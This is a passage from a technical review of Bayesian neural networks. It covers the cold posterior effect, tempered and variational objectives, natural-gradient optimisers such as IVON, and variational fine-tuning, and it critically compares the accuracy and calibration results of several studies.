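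Wenzel and colleagues also found signs of the effect in earlier work. Several published variational methods had used λ between 0.1 and 0.5, and Ashukha and colleagues had used values as low as 0.00001. As of early 2020, Wenzel and colleagues knew of no published Bayesian deep network that performed well at T = 1.

### Rival explanations

One explanation for the benefit of low temperatures is the way people build datasets. Laurence Aitchison proposed it in 2021, and Marek and colleagues summarise his theory. Benchmark images tend to have labels that are beyond dispute. Suppose three people label each image and the dataset keeps only those on which they agree. If each person picks a class with probability p, all three pick it with probability p³. The correct likelihood is then the ordinary one cubed, which is equivalent to tempering with λ = 1/3. If this were the main cause, accurate sampling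 on CIFAR-10 should favour a low temperature. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues found no such effect with near-exact samples.

Data augmentation has stronger support as an explanation. In the usual implementation, the K altered versions of an image together count as one observation, so each counts as 1/K. This makes the likelihood too weak, and a low temperature partly corrects it. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment without augmentation, and the effect disappeared. But Seth Nabarro and colleagues later built a likelihood that handles augmentation properly, and Marek and colleagues report that the effect remained. The film-review classifier is also hard to explain this way, because Wenzel and colleagues trained it without augmentation.

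Kapoor, Maddox and colleagues (2022), in *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification*, show why a weak likelihood matters so much in classification. A regression model has an explicit setting for label noise, but the standard classification likelihood does not. If the prior treats every possible set of class probabilities for a training image as equally plausible, the expected confidence in the correct label at temperature T is (T + 1)/(CT + 1), where C is the number of classes. With ten classes, this is 18% at T = 1, 55% at T = 0.1 and 92% at T = 0.01. A real network is much more than 18% confident at T = 1 because it learns from all the images together, so the formula indicates the direction of the effect but not its size.

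The prior may also contribute to the cold posterior effect. When Wenzel and colleagues drew ResNet-20 weights from the standard Gaussian prior, each sampled network assigned nearly all the CIFAR-10 images to the same few classes. This is an unrealistic assumption about photographs, yet changing the prior's variance did not remove the effect. In *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited*, Fortuin, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2021) used the effect to test other priors, reasoning that a better prior should reduce the benefit of cooling. Priors with heavier tails than a Gaussian did reduce it when they used a sampler, but the choice of prior made little difference with mean-field inference.

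In 2023, Yijie Zhang and colleagues proved that whenever a cold posterior predicts better than the ordinary posterior, the ordinary one is underfitting. Noisy augmentation, a poor prior or the wrong likelihood could each cause that underfitting, so their result doesn't compete with those explanations. Arbel, Pitas and colleagues reviewed the proposed causes in *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) and concluded that none fully explained the effect.

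These explanations all concern the data or the model, so they apply to any method that approximates the posterior. Mean-field training, however, can require a low temperature even when the prior and likelihood are exactly right, as Odgers and colleagues showed for linear regression.

Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (*Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, 2026) looked for this extra cause in image classifiers. They trained without augmentation on MNIST, FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, and varied T from 1 down to 0.0000001 with four families of prior and seven inference methods. Bayes by Backprop and IVON did much better at low temperatures. Methods that train a group of networks and push them apart were far less sensitive to temperature, and the family of prior hardly mattered for any method.

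This is the best evidence so far that much of the benefit of cooling in mean-field training comes from the approximation. Augmentation cannot explain it, and near-exact sampling without augmentation had shown no benefit from cooling, although on a different network. But even at their best temperatures, the two mean-field methods were the weakest of the seven. Better tuning could narrow that gap, because Cheng and colleagues chose settings by validation accuracy, searched only a small grid and kept the scale of each prior fixed.

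### Accuracy against calibration when only the width changes

*The Fine Print on Tempered Posteriors* is the study that most directly measures accuracy against calibration as the temperature varies. Pitas and Arbel (2023) used the Laplace approximation instead of mean-field variational training, fitting a Gaussian around an ordinarily trained network and varying the temperature afterwards. The centre of the Gaussian never moved, so the experiment separates the effect of noise in the weights from any harm the KL penalty does during training.

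They trained ten networks on each of four datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and FashionMNIST. Each prediction averaged 100 weight samples.

- **Accuracy:** The coldest setting, which is just the original network, was almost always the most accurate. Test error fell quickly as the Gaussian narrowed and then levelled off.
- **NLL:** The best temperature was below 1, equal to 1 or above 1, depending on the dataset.
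- **ECE:** Some weight noise improved calibration, but it reduced accuracy on every dataset except FashionMNIST.

Results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 were similar with data augmentation.

This trade-off is real and resembles the one people attribute to variational training, but it is avoidable because temperature scaling of the logits doesn't change accuracy. Pitas and Arbel also passed the sampled weights through the full network, although the curvature estimate behind their Gaussian treats the network as linear near its trained weights. Samples outside that region may be worse than intended, which would exaggerate the harm from noise.

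Their result differs from that of Wenzel and colleagues, whose cold average beat a single network. This is probably because Wenzel and colleagues averaged networks saved at widely separated points in a long run, which can still differ when T is close to zero, whereas a Laplace approximation at the same temperature contains only one network.

Pitas and Arbel doubt that there is anything special about λ = 1. They point to PAC-Bayes bounds, which limit the average loss of randomly sampled networks on new data. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of n training examples,

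loss on new data ≤ training loss + (λ/n) × { KL(q ‖ prior) + log(1/δ) + Ψ }

where Ψ depends on λ and on how far training losses tend to stray from true ones. Minimising the right-hand side over q with λ = 1 is the same as maximising the ordinary variational objective. Nothing guarantees that λ = 1 gives the lowest bound, however, so someone who cares about performance on new data has no reason to insist on it. The weakness of this argument is that such bounds are often loose, as Pitas and Arbel acknowledge.

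They also tested the idea that temperature merely corrects a wrong assumption about label noise. If that were true, one temperature should suit every network trained on the same data. They held the data, prior and temperature fixed and compared Gaussians fitted around ten networks of similar accuracy. At intermediate temperatures, test error varied widely from one network to another. The right temperature therefore depends partly on which solution training found, and probably on how sharply the loss curves there.

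### Learning the prior's means

Instead of weakening the whole KL penalty, one can change the prior so that it no longer pulls so hard in the wrong places. Tomczak and colleagues gave each weight's prior an unknown mean with a Gaussian distribution of its own. The best distribution for that mean has an exact formula, so they could substitute it into the objective and eliminate it. They call the result a collapsed bound. Apart from constants, the penalty for one weight becomes

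(σ² + aμ²)/(2s²) − log σ

where a is between 0 and 1. Setting a = 1 recovers the ordinary penalty. They recommend a = 0.05, which makes it 20 times cheaper to move a mean away from zero and leaves the penalty on the variance unchanged.

This helps stop idle units from adding noise to predictions. A strongly negative bias silences a ReLU unit however noisy its other weights are. With s = 1, a bias of −2 adds 2 nats to the ordinary penalty, but only 0.1 nats when a = 0.05. Tomczak and colleagues found that training silenced idle units this way in a small regression network, giving them biases of about −2.

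On MNIST, with two layers of 400 units, the change cut the error rate from 2.42% to 1.34% and halved the NLL from 0.094 to 0.047. Multiplying the entire KL penalty by λ = 0.5 instead made little difference, giving an error rate of 2.43% and an NLL of 0.092. One reason may be that tempering leaves unused weights at the prior. But 0.5 is a mild reduction for this literature, and a much smaller λ might have helped.

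The results for ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, are directly relevant to the supposed trade-off. STL-10 is a set of photographs with only 5,000 labelled training images.

| Dataset | Error, ordinary | Error, fixed prior | Error, learned means | NLL, ordinary | NLL, fixed prior | NLL, learned means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 15.31% | 22.92% | 13.34% | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.39 |
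| CIFAR-100 | 47.92% | 59.46% | 40.39% | 4.25 | 2.23 | 1.53 |
| SVHN | 4.94% | 5.73% | 3.75% | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| STL-10 | 29.30% | 66.58% | 39.75% | 1.64 | 1.61 | 1.10 |

With a fixed prior, mean-field networks made more errors than ordinary networks on all four datasets but had a better NLL. Learning the means of the prior lowered both error and NLL on every dataset. It removed the loss of accuracy on three datasets but left a gap of about ten points on STL-10, which has the fewest examples per weight.

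The ordinary networks were weak, though. Their 15.31% error rate on CIFAR-10 is about twice that of the smaller ResNet-20 that Wenzel and colleagues trained. On CIFAR-100, the ordinary network classified about half the images correctly but had an NLL of 4.25, not far from the 4.61 of uniform guessing. It must have been very overconfident, and temperature scaling would have removed much of that. The table is therefore good evidence that a better prior repairs mean-field training, but it is weak evidence that the repaired version beats a well-trained ordinary network.

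### A prior that favours confidence

Marek and colleagues asked whether a prior could have the same effect as a low temperature. They first confirmed that changing the scale of a Gaussian prior doesn't help. The scale determined how confident networks were before training but had almost no effect on their confidence afterward. At T = 1, confidence stayed low at every scale they tried.

Marek and colleagues' alternative acts on the predicted probabilities instead of the weights. It builds on the Dirichlet distribution, whose density is proportional to the product of the class probabilities, each raised to the power α − 1. When α is below 1, this density grows without limit as any probability approaches zero. That usually favours confident predictions, but it also means the density does not define a valid prior over weights. Their fix, called DirClip, treats any log-probability below a chosen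 floor, such as −10, as equal to the floor.

On CIFAR-10 with augmentation, the accuracy of a ResNet-20 sampled at T = 1 rose from 88% to 99% on the training images and from 89% to almost 94% on the test images, nearly matching a cold posterior. Training accuracy started low and rose first and most, so the original problem was underfitting.

DirClip is hard to use, however. The prior doesn't depend on the labels, so it can push an early wrong guess towards certainty. From a random start, training worked only with α above 0.8. Below that, accuracy fell to 10%, the same as random guessing. Smaller values worked only if sampling began from a network that already classified every training image correctly. DirClip can also give a poor test likelihood when predictions average only a few samples, so the gain in accuracy does not ensure good probabilities. These experiments used a sampler, and nobody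 has shown that the same prior would fix the accuracy loss in mean-field training.

### Giving the data more weight

Harvey, Petrov and Hughes (2025), in *Learning Hyperparameters via a Data-Emphasized Variational Objective*, multiply the likelihood term by D/N, where D here is the number of weights and N is the number of training examples. This is the same as setting λ = N/D. They wanted to learn settings such as the prior's variance in a single training run, without a validation set. Blundell and colleagues had tried to learn such settings with the ordinary objective, but it had not worked.

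Harvey and colleagues use a Gaussian with one standard deviation shared by all the weights, which makes it easy to see what goes wrong. Let H be the curvature of the loss summed over all weights, and s the prior's standard deviation. In the curvature approximation, the best shared variance σ² satisfies

1/σ² = 1/s² + H/D

If H stays fixed while the network grows, H/D approaches zero and the variance approaches the prior's. Multiplying the likelihood by D/N changes the last term to H/N, which doesn't depend on the network's size. For example, with s = 1, H = 100,000, D = 10 million and N = 1,000, the ordinary objective gives a variance of 0.99 and the reweighted one gives 0.0099. Harvey and colleagues proved corresponding results for a regression model.

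They then adapted a ResNet-50, a pre-trained image classifier with more than a million weights, using 1,000 images from CIFAR-10. Accuracy was 28.6% with the ordinary objective and 87.3% with the reweighted one. The ordinary objective was higher for the 28.6% solution than for the 87.3% one, so poor optimisation did not cause the low accuracy. During ordinary training, the KL penalty shrank towards zero while the fit to the data did not visibly improve.

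This is an extreme case because a network with a single shared variance can't keep its important weights precise while letting the rest vary, as it can with mean-field training. In a regression example, reweighting matched the exact posterior well near the data but was overconfident far from it. Its main benefit for practitioners is speed. Across their image and text tasks, Harvey and colleagues cut a search over settings from more than 88 hours to under three, with similar accuracy.

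### Is a reduced penalty still Bayesian?

Wenzel and colleagues do not think a posterior with T below 1 is properly Bayesian. At T = 0.1, the calculation counts 50,000 images as 500,000 independent ones, which overstates the evidence. The tempered likelihood is also not a proper distribution over labels. If a network gives two classes probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, tempering with λ = 0.5 squares them to 0.36 and 0.16, which add up to only 0.52. In variational training, the objective can exceed the log evidence when λ is below 1, so it is no longer a lower bound.

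Wilson and Izmailov reply that Bayes' rule is optimal only for someone who believes the model, and that someone who knows the model is wrong should let that knowledge affect the posterior, for example through a temperature. Kapoor and colleagues answer the point about improper probabilities by treating λ = 0.1 as a model in which each label was observed ten times, which gives a standard likelihood for counts. *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty* (Adlam, Snoek and Smith, 2020) shows that in Gaussian process regression, any tempered posterior is the exact posterior under some other prior, so tuning the temperature is a way of learning the prior from data.

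These defences are most convincing when there is an independent reason for the temperature, such as a record of how many people checked each label. They are less convincing when someone picks the λ that scores best on validation data, since almost any value could be justified afterwards.

One defence of cooling in mean-field training doesn't require reinterpreting the labels. In linear regression, cooling can bring mean-field predictions on familiar inputs closer to those of the exact, untempered posterior. In a deep classifier, however, nobody can check whether a tuned λ is correcting the approximation, the prior or the likelihood.

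Tuning λ also uses labelled validation data, so a fair comparison would let the ordinary network use the same data for temperature scaling.

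## Experiments that change the optimiser or the shape of the weight distribution

Most of the poor results for variational training come from Bayes by Backprop or similar methods, which adjust each weight's mean and standard deviation by ordinary gradient steps. The optimiser may therefore be responsible for some of the problems attributed to the objective or to the mean-field restriction. Researchers have since used a different kind of step to train the same kind of distribution, an independent Gaussian for each weight, and their results are the strongest evidence against an inherent trade-off between accuracy and calibration.

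### Steps that suit a distribution

The effect of moving a weight's mean depends on how wide the weight's distribution is. If the standard deviation is 1, moving the mean by 0.01 gives a KL divergence between the old and new distributions of 0.00005 nats. If the standard deviation is 0.001, the same move gives 50 nats, and the two distributions barely overlap. Plain gradient descent uses the same learning rate for every weight, so a rate that is safe for a weight with a narrow distribution barely moves the mean of one with a wide distribution.

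In *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*, Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024) also point to the doubled number of parameters and the gradient noise from sampled weights.

Natural-gradient methods measure the size of a step by how much it changes the distribution. For a Gaussian weight, this multiplies the gradient for the mean by the variance, so precise weights take small steps and vague ones take large steps. With ρ as the step size, the updates for the precision and the mean are

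new precision = (1 − ρ) × old precision + ρ × (average curvature + prior precision)

new mean = old mean − ρ × (average gradient) / (new precision)

The averages are over weights drawn from the current distribution, and the gradient includes a term from the prior. The precision is thus a running average of the curvature, and the update to the mean divides the gradient by the curvature, as in Newton's method.

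Computing the exact curvature is impractical for a large network. VOGN (variational online Gauss-Newton) approximates it by squaring each example's gradient separately and averaging the squares. Kazuki Osawa and colleagues obtained promising results with VOGN on ImageNet in 2019. Standard software computes only the average gradient of a minibatch, so VOGN needs extra computation. Shen and colleagues found that training a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 took 0.68 hours with VOGN and 0.38 hours with ordinary SGD.

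Squaring the minibatch's average gradient avoids computing each example's gradient separately, but it estimates the curvature poorly. If 50 gradients are independent and have an expected value of zero, the square of their average is typically a fiftieth of the average of their squares. The curvature estimate is then far too small, so the weights get too much noise. In Shen and colleagues' test, this shortcut gave an accuracy of 88.8% and an ECE of 7.0%, compared with 92.4% and 0.8% for VOGN's estimate.

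### One step of IVON

IVON (improved variational online Newton) estimates the curvature from the minibatch gradient it already has. For each weight, it stores the mean m, a curvature estimate h and a running average g of the gradient. Let N be the number of training examples, α the learning rate and δ the strength of weight decay, which sets the prior. Apart from a start-up correction to g, one step goes as follows.

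1. Draw ε from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and set w = m + σε.
2. Backpropagate to get ĝ, the gradient of the average minibatch loss at w.
3. Estimate the curvature as ĥ = ĝε/σ.
4. Move g a tenth of the way towards ĝ, and move h a much smaller fraction of the way towards ĥ, typically 0.00001.
5. Update m to m − α(g + δm)/(h + δ).
6. Set σ to 1/√(N(h + δ)).

The third step uses the noise in the weights to estimate the curvature. Near the mean m, the gradient at w is roughly a + hσε, where a is the slope at m and h is the true curvature. Multiplying by ε/σ gives aε/σ + hε². The first term averages to zero and the second to h.

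A single estimate is very noisy. With σ = 0.0063 and ĝ = 0.02, the estimate is about 4.8 when ε = 1.5 and about −4.8 when ε = −1.5. IVON therefore updates h slowly. A run of negative estimates could still push h + δ below zero, which would make the variance meaningless, so IVON adds a small correction to the update. If x is the proposed relative change in h + δ, the corrected update multiplies h + δ by 1 + x + x²/2. This factor equals ((1 + x)² + 1)/2, so it is never less than one half.

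IVON took as long as SGD to train the ResNet-20. It took 19% and 23% longer than AdamW to train two sizes of the language model GPT-2. AdamW is a standard optimiser that scales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients.

### Accuracy and calibration from scratch

Shen and colleagues trained image classifiers from random starting weights for 200 passes through the data. In the table, "averaged" means the mean prediction of 64 sampled networks. TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

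| Data and network | Method | Accuracy | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | AdamW | 75.16% | 1.018 | 6.6% |
| | SGD | 76.63% | 0.917 | 3.8% |
| | IVON, variational mean | 77.30% | 0.884 | 3.5% |
| | IVON, averaged | 77.46% | 0.869 | 2.2% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | AdamW | 64.12% | 3.357 | 27.8% |
| | SGD | 74.46% | 1.083 | 11.3% |
| | IVON, variational mean | 74.51% | 1.284 | 15.2% |
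| | IVON, averaged | 75.14% | 0.912 | 2.1% |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-20 | SGD | 51.08% | 1.989 | 2.0% |
| | IVON, variational mean | 50.71% | 2.014 | 2.0% |
| | IVON, averaged | 50.85% | 2.017 | 6.0% |

On ImageNet, IVON improved both accuracy and calibration. Most of the accuracy gain was already present in the variational mean, so training had found a better mean. Shen and colleagues suggest that this is partly because weight noise favours flat solutions, in which case the curvature penalty would help here.

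On CIFAR-100, the calibration gain came from averaging over sampled weights. The variational mean was about as accurate as the SGD network but more overconfident, with an ECE of 15.2% against 11.3%. Averaging cut the ECE to 2.1% and added 0.6 points of accuracy. Someone who runs only the mean to save computation would therefore lose the whole improvement in calibration.

The small ResNet-20 on TinyImageNet was already well calibrated, and averaging tripled its ECE, as expected from the theory of excess predictive variance. This row of Shen and colleagues' results is an exception to their claim that IVON improves on the other optimisers on all datasets and metrics.

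The baselines did not use temperature scaling, which would probably have removed much of SGD's calibration error, so IVON's lead in ECE may matter less than its lead in accuracy. The ImageNet networks all used filter response normalisation because IVON does not work well with batch normalisation, so the test leaves out batch-normalised networks, the most common kind. SGD's accuracy on ImageNet also varied by about 0.45 points between runs, more than half of the 0.83 points by which it trailed IVON.

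A comparison on CIFAR-10 comes closest to isolating the optimiser. Bayes by Backprop and IVON trained the same ResNet-20 from the same initial weight distribution, both with the full KL penalty.

| Method | Accuracy | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 91.86% | 0.288 | 4.0% |
| Bayes by Backprop | 91.09% | 0.289 | 5.3% |
| VOGN | 92.37% | 0.226 | 0.8% |
| IVON | 92.71% | 0.219 | 0.8% |
| Deep ensemble of five | 93.57% | 0.198 | 1.4% |
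| Five IVON runs combined | 94.37% | 0.179 | 2.9% |

Bayes by Backprop was less accurate than SGD, but the natural-gradient methods were more accurate, so the family of distributions did not cause the loss. The deep ensemble beat a single IVON run on accuracy and NLL, but not on ECE. Five combined IVON runs beat the deep ensemble on accuracy and NLL but had a worse ECE. In Jordahn and colleagues' CIFAR-100 tests, however, five combined IVON networks had a slightly worse NLL than a plain ensemble, so it is unclear whether IVON reliably improves an ensemble.

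On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, IVON did best when the corruption was mild but clearly worse than SWAG when it was severe. In the 2019 MNIST results, by contrast, variational training had its largest advantage under heavy distortion.

Shen and colleagues also trained GPT-2 models from scratch to predict the next piece of text, which is a classification problem with tens of thousands of classes. The largest model, with 773 million weights, had a perplexity (the exponential of the NLL) of 12.6 with variational training and 13.0 with AdamW. The gain is only 0.03 nats per prediction, but it shows that variational training can train networks this large without losing accuracy.

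### Narrow noise and slow averaging

IVON's results depend on the starting value of h, which sets the initial amount of noise in the weights. Shen and colleagues varied this value for the ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. The standard deviations below follow from their settings.

| Initial h | Initial standard deviation | Accuracy | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.129 | 9.9% | 2.303 | 0.3% |
| 0.01 | 0.044 | 86.7% | 0.448 | 10.2% |
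| 0.05 | 0.020 | 91.7% | 0.278 | 6.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.0063 | 92.7% | 0.217 | 0.7% |
| 5 | 0.0020 | 92.3% | 0.261 | 3.3% |

With the widest initial weight distribution, the trained network guessed uniformly among the ten classes. Somewhat narrower ones gave classifiers that worked but did worse than the best one on every score. With very little noise, accuracy stayed high but ECE rose towards that of an ordinary network. The best initial width, 0.0063, is close to the 0.007 that Ashukha and colleagues used for their variational networks. In IVON's favour, Shen and colleagues tuned the settings on this network alone and reused them for the other CIFAR and TinyImageNet networks.

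The noise level of the weights may stay close to its starting value. With a batch size of 50, 200 passes through CIFAR-10 take 200,000 steps. Since h moves by a fraction of 0.00001 at each step, about 14% of its starting value remains at the end (0.99999 to the power 200,000 is 0.135). Even for a weight that has no effect on the loss, h would fall only from 0.5 to about 0.07, giving a standard deviation of 0.017. At the optimum, such a weight should have the prior's standard deviation, which is 0.316 under these settings.

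In the variational objective, a weight with a standard deviation of 0.017 has a KL penalty of at least 2.4 nats, or about 650,000 nats for the network's 272,000 weights. By the earlier estimate, uniform guessing gives a loss of only about 115,000 nats, plus a small KL penalty. On these rough figures, a network that has learned nothing would score over 500,000 nats better on the objective than the trained classifier. The calculation assumes that the curvature estimates do not average below zero for most weights, but the margin is large.

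IVON therefore appears to succeed without finding the best solution to the variational objective. It starts with little noise, follows the objective's gradients and stops long before the variances have settled. The result shows that useful weight noise, good accuracy and good calibration can coexist at a point that scores poorly on the objective. It does not contradict the theoretical limits on mean-field training, which concern the optimum.

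*VIKING* (Fadel, Roy and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a different weight distribution, offers some independent evidence. It reports that IVON tends to learn almost the same variance for every weight, and shows this for a network trained on CIFAR-10. An accurate mean-field approximation should have unequal variances, because the fit depends much more on some weights than on others. Slow averaging from a shared starting value would explain the similarity, though Fadel and colleagues used much lower learning rates than Shen and colleagues did.

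IVON's N setting also controls the noise. It need not be the true number of training examples, and a larger value has the same effect as a smaller multiplier on the KL penalty. Shen and colleagues used the true number in their image experiments, so these classifiers apparently needed no tempering. However, the narrow start and slow averaging probably had some of the same effect as tempering. The difference in settings may also explain why Cheng and colleagues found that IVON did much better at low temperatures.

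### A report of divergence

Herbrich, Schlosser and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Message Approximation (DMA)*, report that IVON diverged on 14 of 20 datasets, each with 200 data points, when training a regression network with 83 weights. On the other six, its median NLL outside the training range was 2.11. Their own method, which passes Gaussian approximations through the network without a gradient learning rate, had a median of 0.79 over all 20.

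Herbrich and colleagues selected IVON's settings through a sweep on one dataset and then kept them fixed. The chosen settings move h by 0.0001 at each step, ten times faster than usual, and Shen and colleagues warn that training can become unstable at that rate. Herbrich and colleagues describe IVON as averaging squared gradients, which is not how it estimates curvature. If their code did the same, they tested a different algorithm. Their paper gives the size of the sweep as 54, 128 and 160 combinations in different places.

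Even a flawless version of this test would be weak evidence about large classifiers. For the same curvature of 0.5, IVON gives a weight a standard deviation of about 0.1 with 200 examples and 0.0063 with 50,000, so the weights are much noisier on small datasets. The test also used all the data and a single draw of the weights at each step, and training lasted only 500 steps. On ImageNet, IVON's accuracy varied by only 0.07 points between runs. The poor text results and failed molecule training that Jordahn and colleagues reported are better reasons to doubt that IVON works reliably with standard settings.

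### What independent weights still fail to do

IVON keeps the mean-field restriction to independent Gaussian weights. Its results show that this restriction alone is not enough to prevent a network from training on ImageNet, make it less accurate than an ordinary network, or leave it badly calibrated on images like those it was trained on.

It is less clear whether IVON approximates the posterior well. An earlier version won both tracks of a 2021 competition that scored methods by how closely their predictions matched those of a reference posterior computed on hundreds of TPUs. But the winning entry combined five independently trained IVON runs, so its success may be largely due to covering several solutions.

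Evidence on uncertainty in gaps between clusters of data is also mixed. Shen and colleagues show a small example in which IVON's uncertainty grows in the gap, as it should. Fadel and colleagues tested IVON on ten points from a sine curve. It fitted the data well, but its sampled functions gave little useful information about uncertainty. Neither example overturns the theorem by Foong, Burt and colleagues for networks with one hidden layer, where only a different weight distribution can remove the limit on uncertainty in the gap.

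### Separating constrained and free directions

VIKING divides the directions in weight space into two sets, constrained and free, and uses one variance for each set instead of millions of independent variances. A small move in a constrained direction changes the network's loss on at least one training example, while a small move in a free direction leaves every training loss the same. A network with 272,000 weights and 50,000 training images has at most 50,000 constrained directions, and therefore at least 222,000 free ones.

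To sample a network, the algorithm draws independent noise for every weight and splits it into a constrained part and a free part. It then multiplies each part by its own standard deviation and adds both to the mean. The directions generally involve many weights, so the weights become correlated. In the earlier example with two weights and one informed direction, this distribution, unlike independent Gaussians, can match the exact posterior.

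Finding the free part requires solving a system of equations with one row per training example. Fadel and colleagues avoid building the full system by working through the minibatches in turn and removing from the noise whatever would change the losses in each one. The free directions shift as the mean moves, so the algorithm keeps mixing in fresh noise. Each update needs about ten extra backward passes.

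They compared VIKING with an ordinary network, IVON and an ensemble of five.

| Dataset | Method | Accuracy | Mean confidence | NLL | Reported ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary network | 82.4% | 86.9% | 0.536 | 7.5% |
| | VIKING | 87.7% | 89.3% | 0.407 | 4.1% |
| | IVON | 83.5% | 76.3% | 0.817 | 8.6% |
| | Ensemble | 91.9% | 89.1% | 0.486 | 6.4% |
| SVHN | Ordinary network | 94.7% | 96.3% | 0.201 | 5.5% |
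| | VIKING | 96.0% | 96.4% | 0.177 | 2.8% |
| | IVON | 94.3% | 88.8% | 0.302 | 8.2% |
| | Ensemble | 96.5% | 95.5% | 0.231 | 5.1% |

VIKING was more accurate than the ordinary network on these datasets and on the three others in the study, and its mean confidence was closer to its accuracy. The ensemble was even more accurate than VIKING on every dataset where the ensemble was tested.

The ECE figures are unlikely to follow the usual definition. On MNIST, the ordinary network was right on 98.6% of images with a mean confidence of 99.6%, so the usual ECE could be at most 1.8%, yet the reported value is 24.7%. The ensemble's NLL is also suspicious. It is worse than the ordinary network's on three of the four datasets with an ensemble, although averaging the members' probabilities can't give a worse NLL than the average of their individual NLLs. Either the members were worse networks than the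 ordinary one or the ensemble's NLL was calculated differently. Comparing accuracy with mean confidence is safer than relying on the reported ECE or NLL.

The baselines were also weak. Shen and colleagues reached 91.9% on CIFAR-10 with SGD and 92.7% with IVON, using a ResNet of about the same size. Fadel and colleagues tried only learning rates of 0.001 and 0.0001 for IVON, whereas Shen and colleagues used 0.2. Fadel and colleagues' table is therefore poor evidence against IVON.

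VIKING's gains cannot be attributed to correlations between weights alone. Fadel and colleagues multiplied the KL penalty by 0.0001 or less, because it otherwise tended to dominate training. They also set the prior variance equal to the variance in the free directions, so noise there adds nothing to the penalty. Either change could also improve the fit of a mean-field network. A fair test would train independent Gaussians with the same reduced penalty and a learned prior.

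### Low-rank weights and bounded noise

Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks*, reduce the number of random quantities instead. They write each m × n weight matrix as the product of an m × r matrix and an r × n matrix, with r much smaller than m or n, and give every entry of both factors its own Gaussian. A layer with 1,000 inputs, 1,000 outputs and r = 15 then has 30,000 random entries rather than a million. At the 1.93 nats per entry used earlier, the KL penalty falls from 1.93 million nats to 58,000, well within what the gain in log-likelihood on a training set the size of CIFAR-10 can offset.

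The product also makes weights correlated, as in the linear networks that Farquhar and colleagues analysed. When r = 1, two weights in the same row share a factor. If that factor has a mean of 1, the other two factors have means of 2 and −3, and all three have a standard deviation of 0.1, the weights have a correlation of −0.85. The correlation is negative because a change in the shared factor moves the two weights in opposite directions.

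Toure and Stephens trained fully connected, LSTM and transformer networks on tabular, text, time-series and image data. The low-rank version often beat full-size mean-field training on accuracy and NLL, and often improved calibration. It was competitive with ensembles of five networks while using up to 33 times fewer parameters, although the ensembles could still have better likelihoods on familiar data. These results suggest that variational training can lose less accuracy when fewer quantities are random. However, they don't separate the effect of the smaller penalty from that of the added correlations, and a low rank can itself lower accuracy if a layer needs more independent directions than the rank r allows.

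*The Bayesian Learning Rule Beyond KL Geometry* (Sklaviadis, Lin and colleagues, 2026) changes the tails of the weight distribution. A Gaussian gives some probability to values at any distance from its mean. In a network with 272,000 independent Gaussian weights, about 730 fall more than three standard deviations from their means in each draw. Training may shift the means away from the most probable weights to keep such draws out of regions with high loss. A bounded-support q-Gaussian has a similar shape near its mean but gives zero probability to values beyond a fixed distance. A q-Gaussian is bounded when q is below 1, an ordinary Gaussian when q equals 1, and heavy-tailed when q is above 1.

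With bounded distributions, the usual KL penalty can be infinite or undefined, because one distribution may give zero probability to weights that are possible under the other. Sklaviadis and colleagues replace it with a related measure that keeps the natural-gradient update simple, so their experiments change the objective as well as the shape of the distribution. The code for their optimisers differs from IVON's by only a few lines.

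In a logistic regression on credit applications, lowering q moved the mean closer to the peak of the posterior, as intended. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the version with independent weights was competitive with a well-tuned IVON without further tuning, so removing the tails made no large difference. On MNIST, the heavy-tailed version was the most accurate and the bounded version was the best calibrated. Changing only the shape of the noise can therefore produce a trade-off between accuracy and calibration, even among optimisers that otherwise work well.

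## Variational fine-tuning of large pre-trained models

Most of the networks discussed so far were trained from random starting weights. Large models are usually pre-trained on a huge general dataset and then fine-tuned on a small one. Variational methods could work better for fine-tuning than for training from scratch. The means start at a good solution, so training does not have to find one despite the weight noise. If the prior is centred on the pre-trained weights and the KL penalty pulls the network back to it, the result is the pre-trained model rather than a network that guesses at random. Ordinary fine-tuning on scarce data also tends to overfit, and variational training has compared most favourably with baselines that overfit.

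Overfitting makes fine-tuned models badly overconfident. In *BLoB*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama2-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights, on the small version of WinoGrande, a set of two-choice questions. The model answered 69% of the test questions correctly, but its NLL was 3.17, far worse than the 0.69 it would have scored by giving both answers equal probability on every question.

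### Low-rank adaptation

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the pre-trained weights and learns a small correction to them. For a weight matrix W₀ with d rows and k columns, it trains a d × r matrix B and an r × k matrix A, with r much smaller than d and k, and replaces W₀ with W₀ + BA. B starts at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly like the pre-trained one. With d = k = 4,096 and r = 8, A and B together have 65,536 entries, 1/256 as many as W₀. Adding BA to W₀ after training gives an adapted model that takes no extra computation to run.

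*Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle several kinds of input, notes that a posterior over A and B is far easier to approximate than one over W₀. However, the KL penalty can still far outweigh the data. Adapting 64 matrices of this size trains 4.2 million weights, which would add 8.1 million nats to the loss at the earlier figure of 1.93 nats per weight. Learning a thousand four-choice questions perfectly improves the likelihood term by only 1,386 nats over guessing. Variational fine-tuning therefore usually needs a much weaker penalty.

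### Weight noise in the last layers

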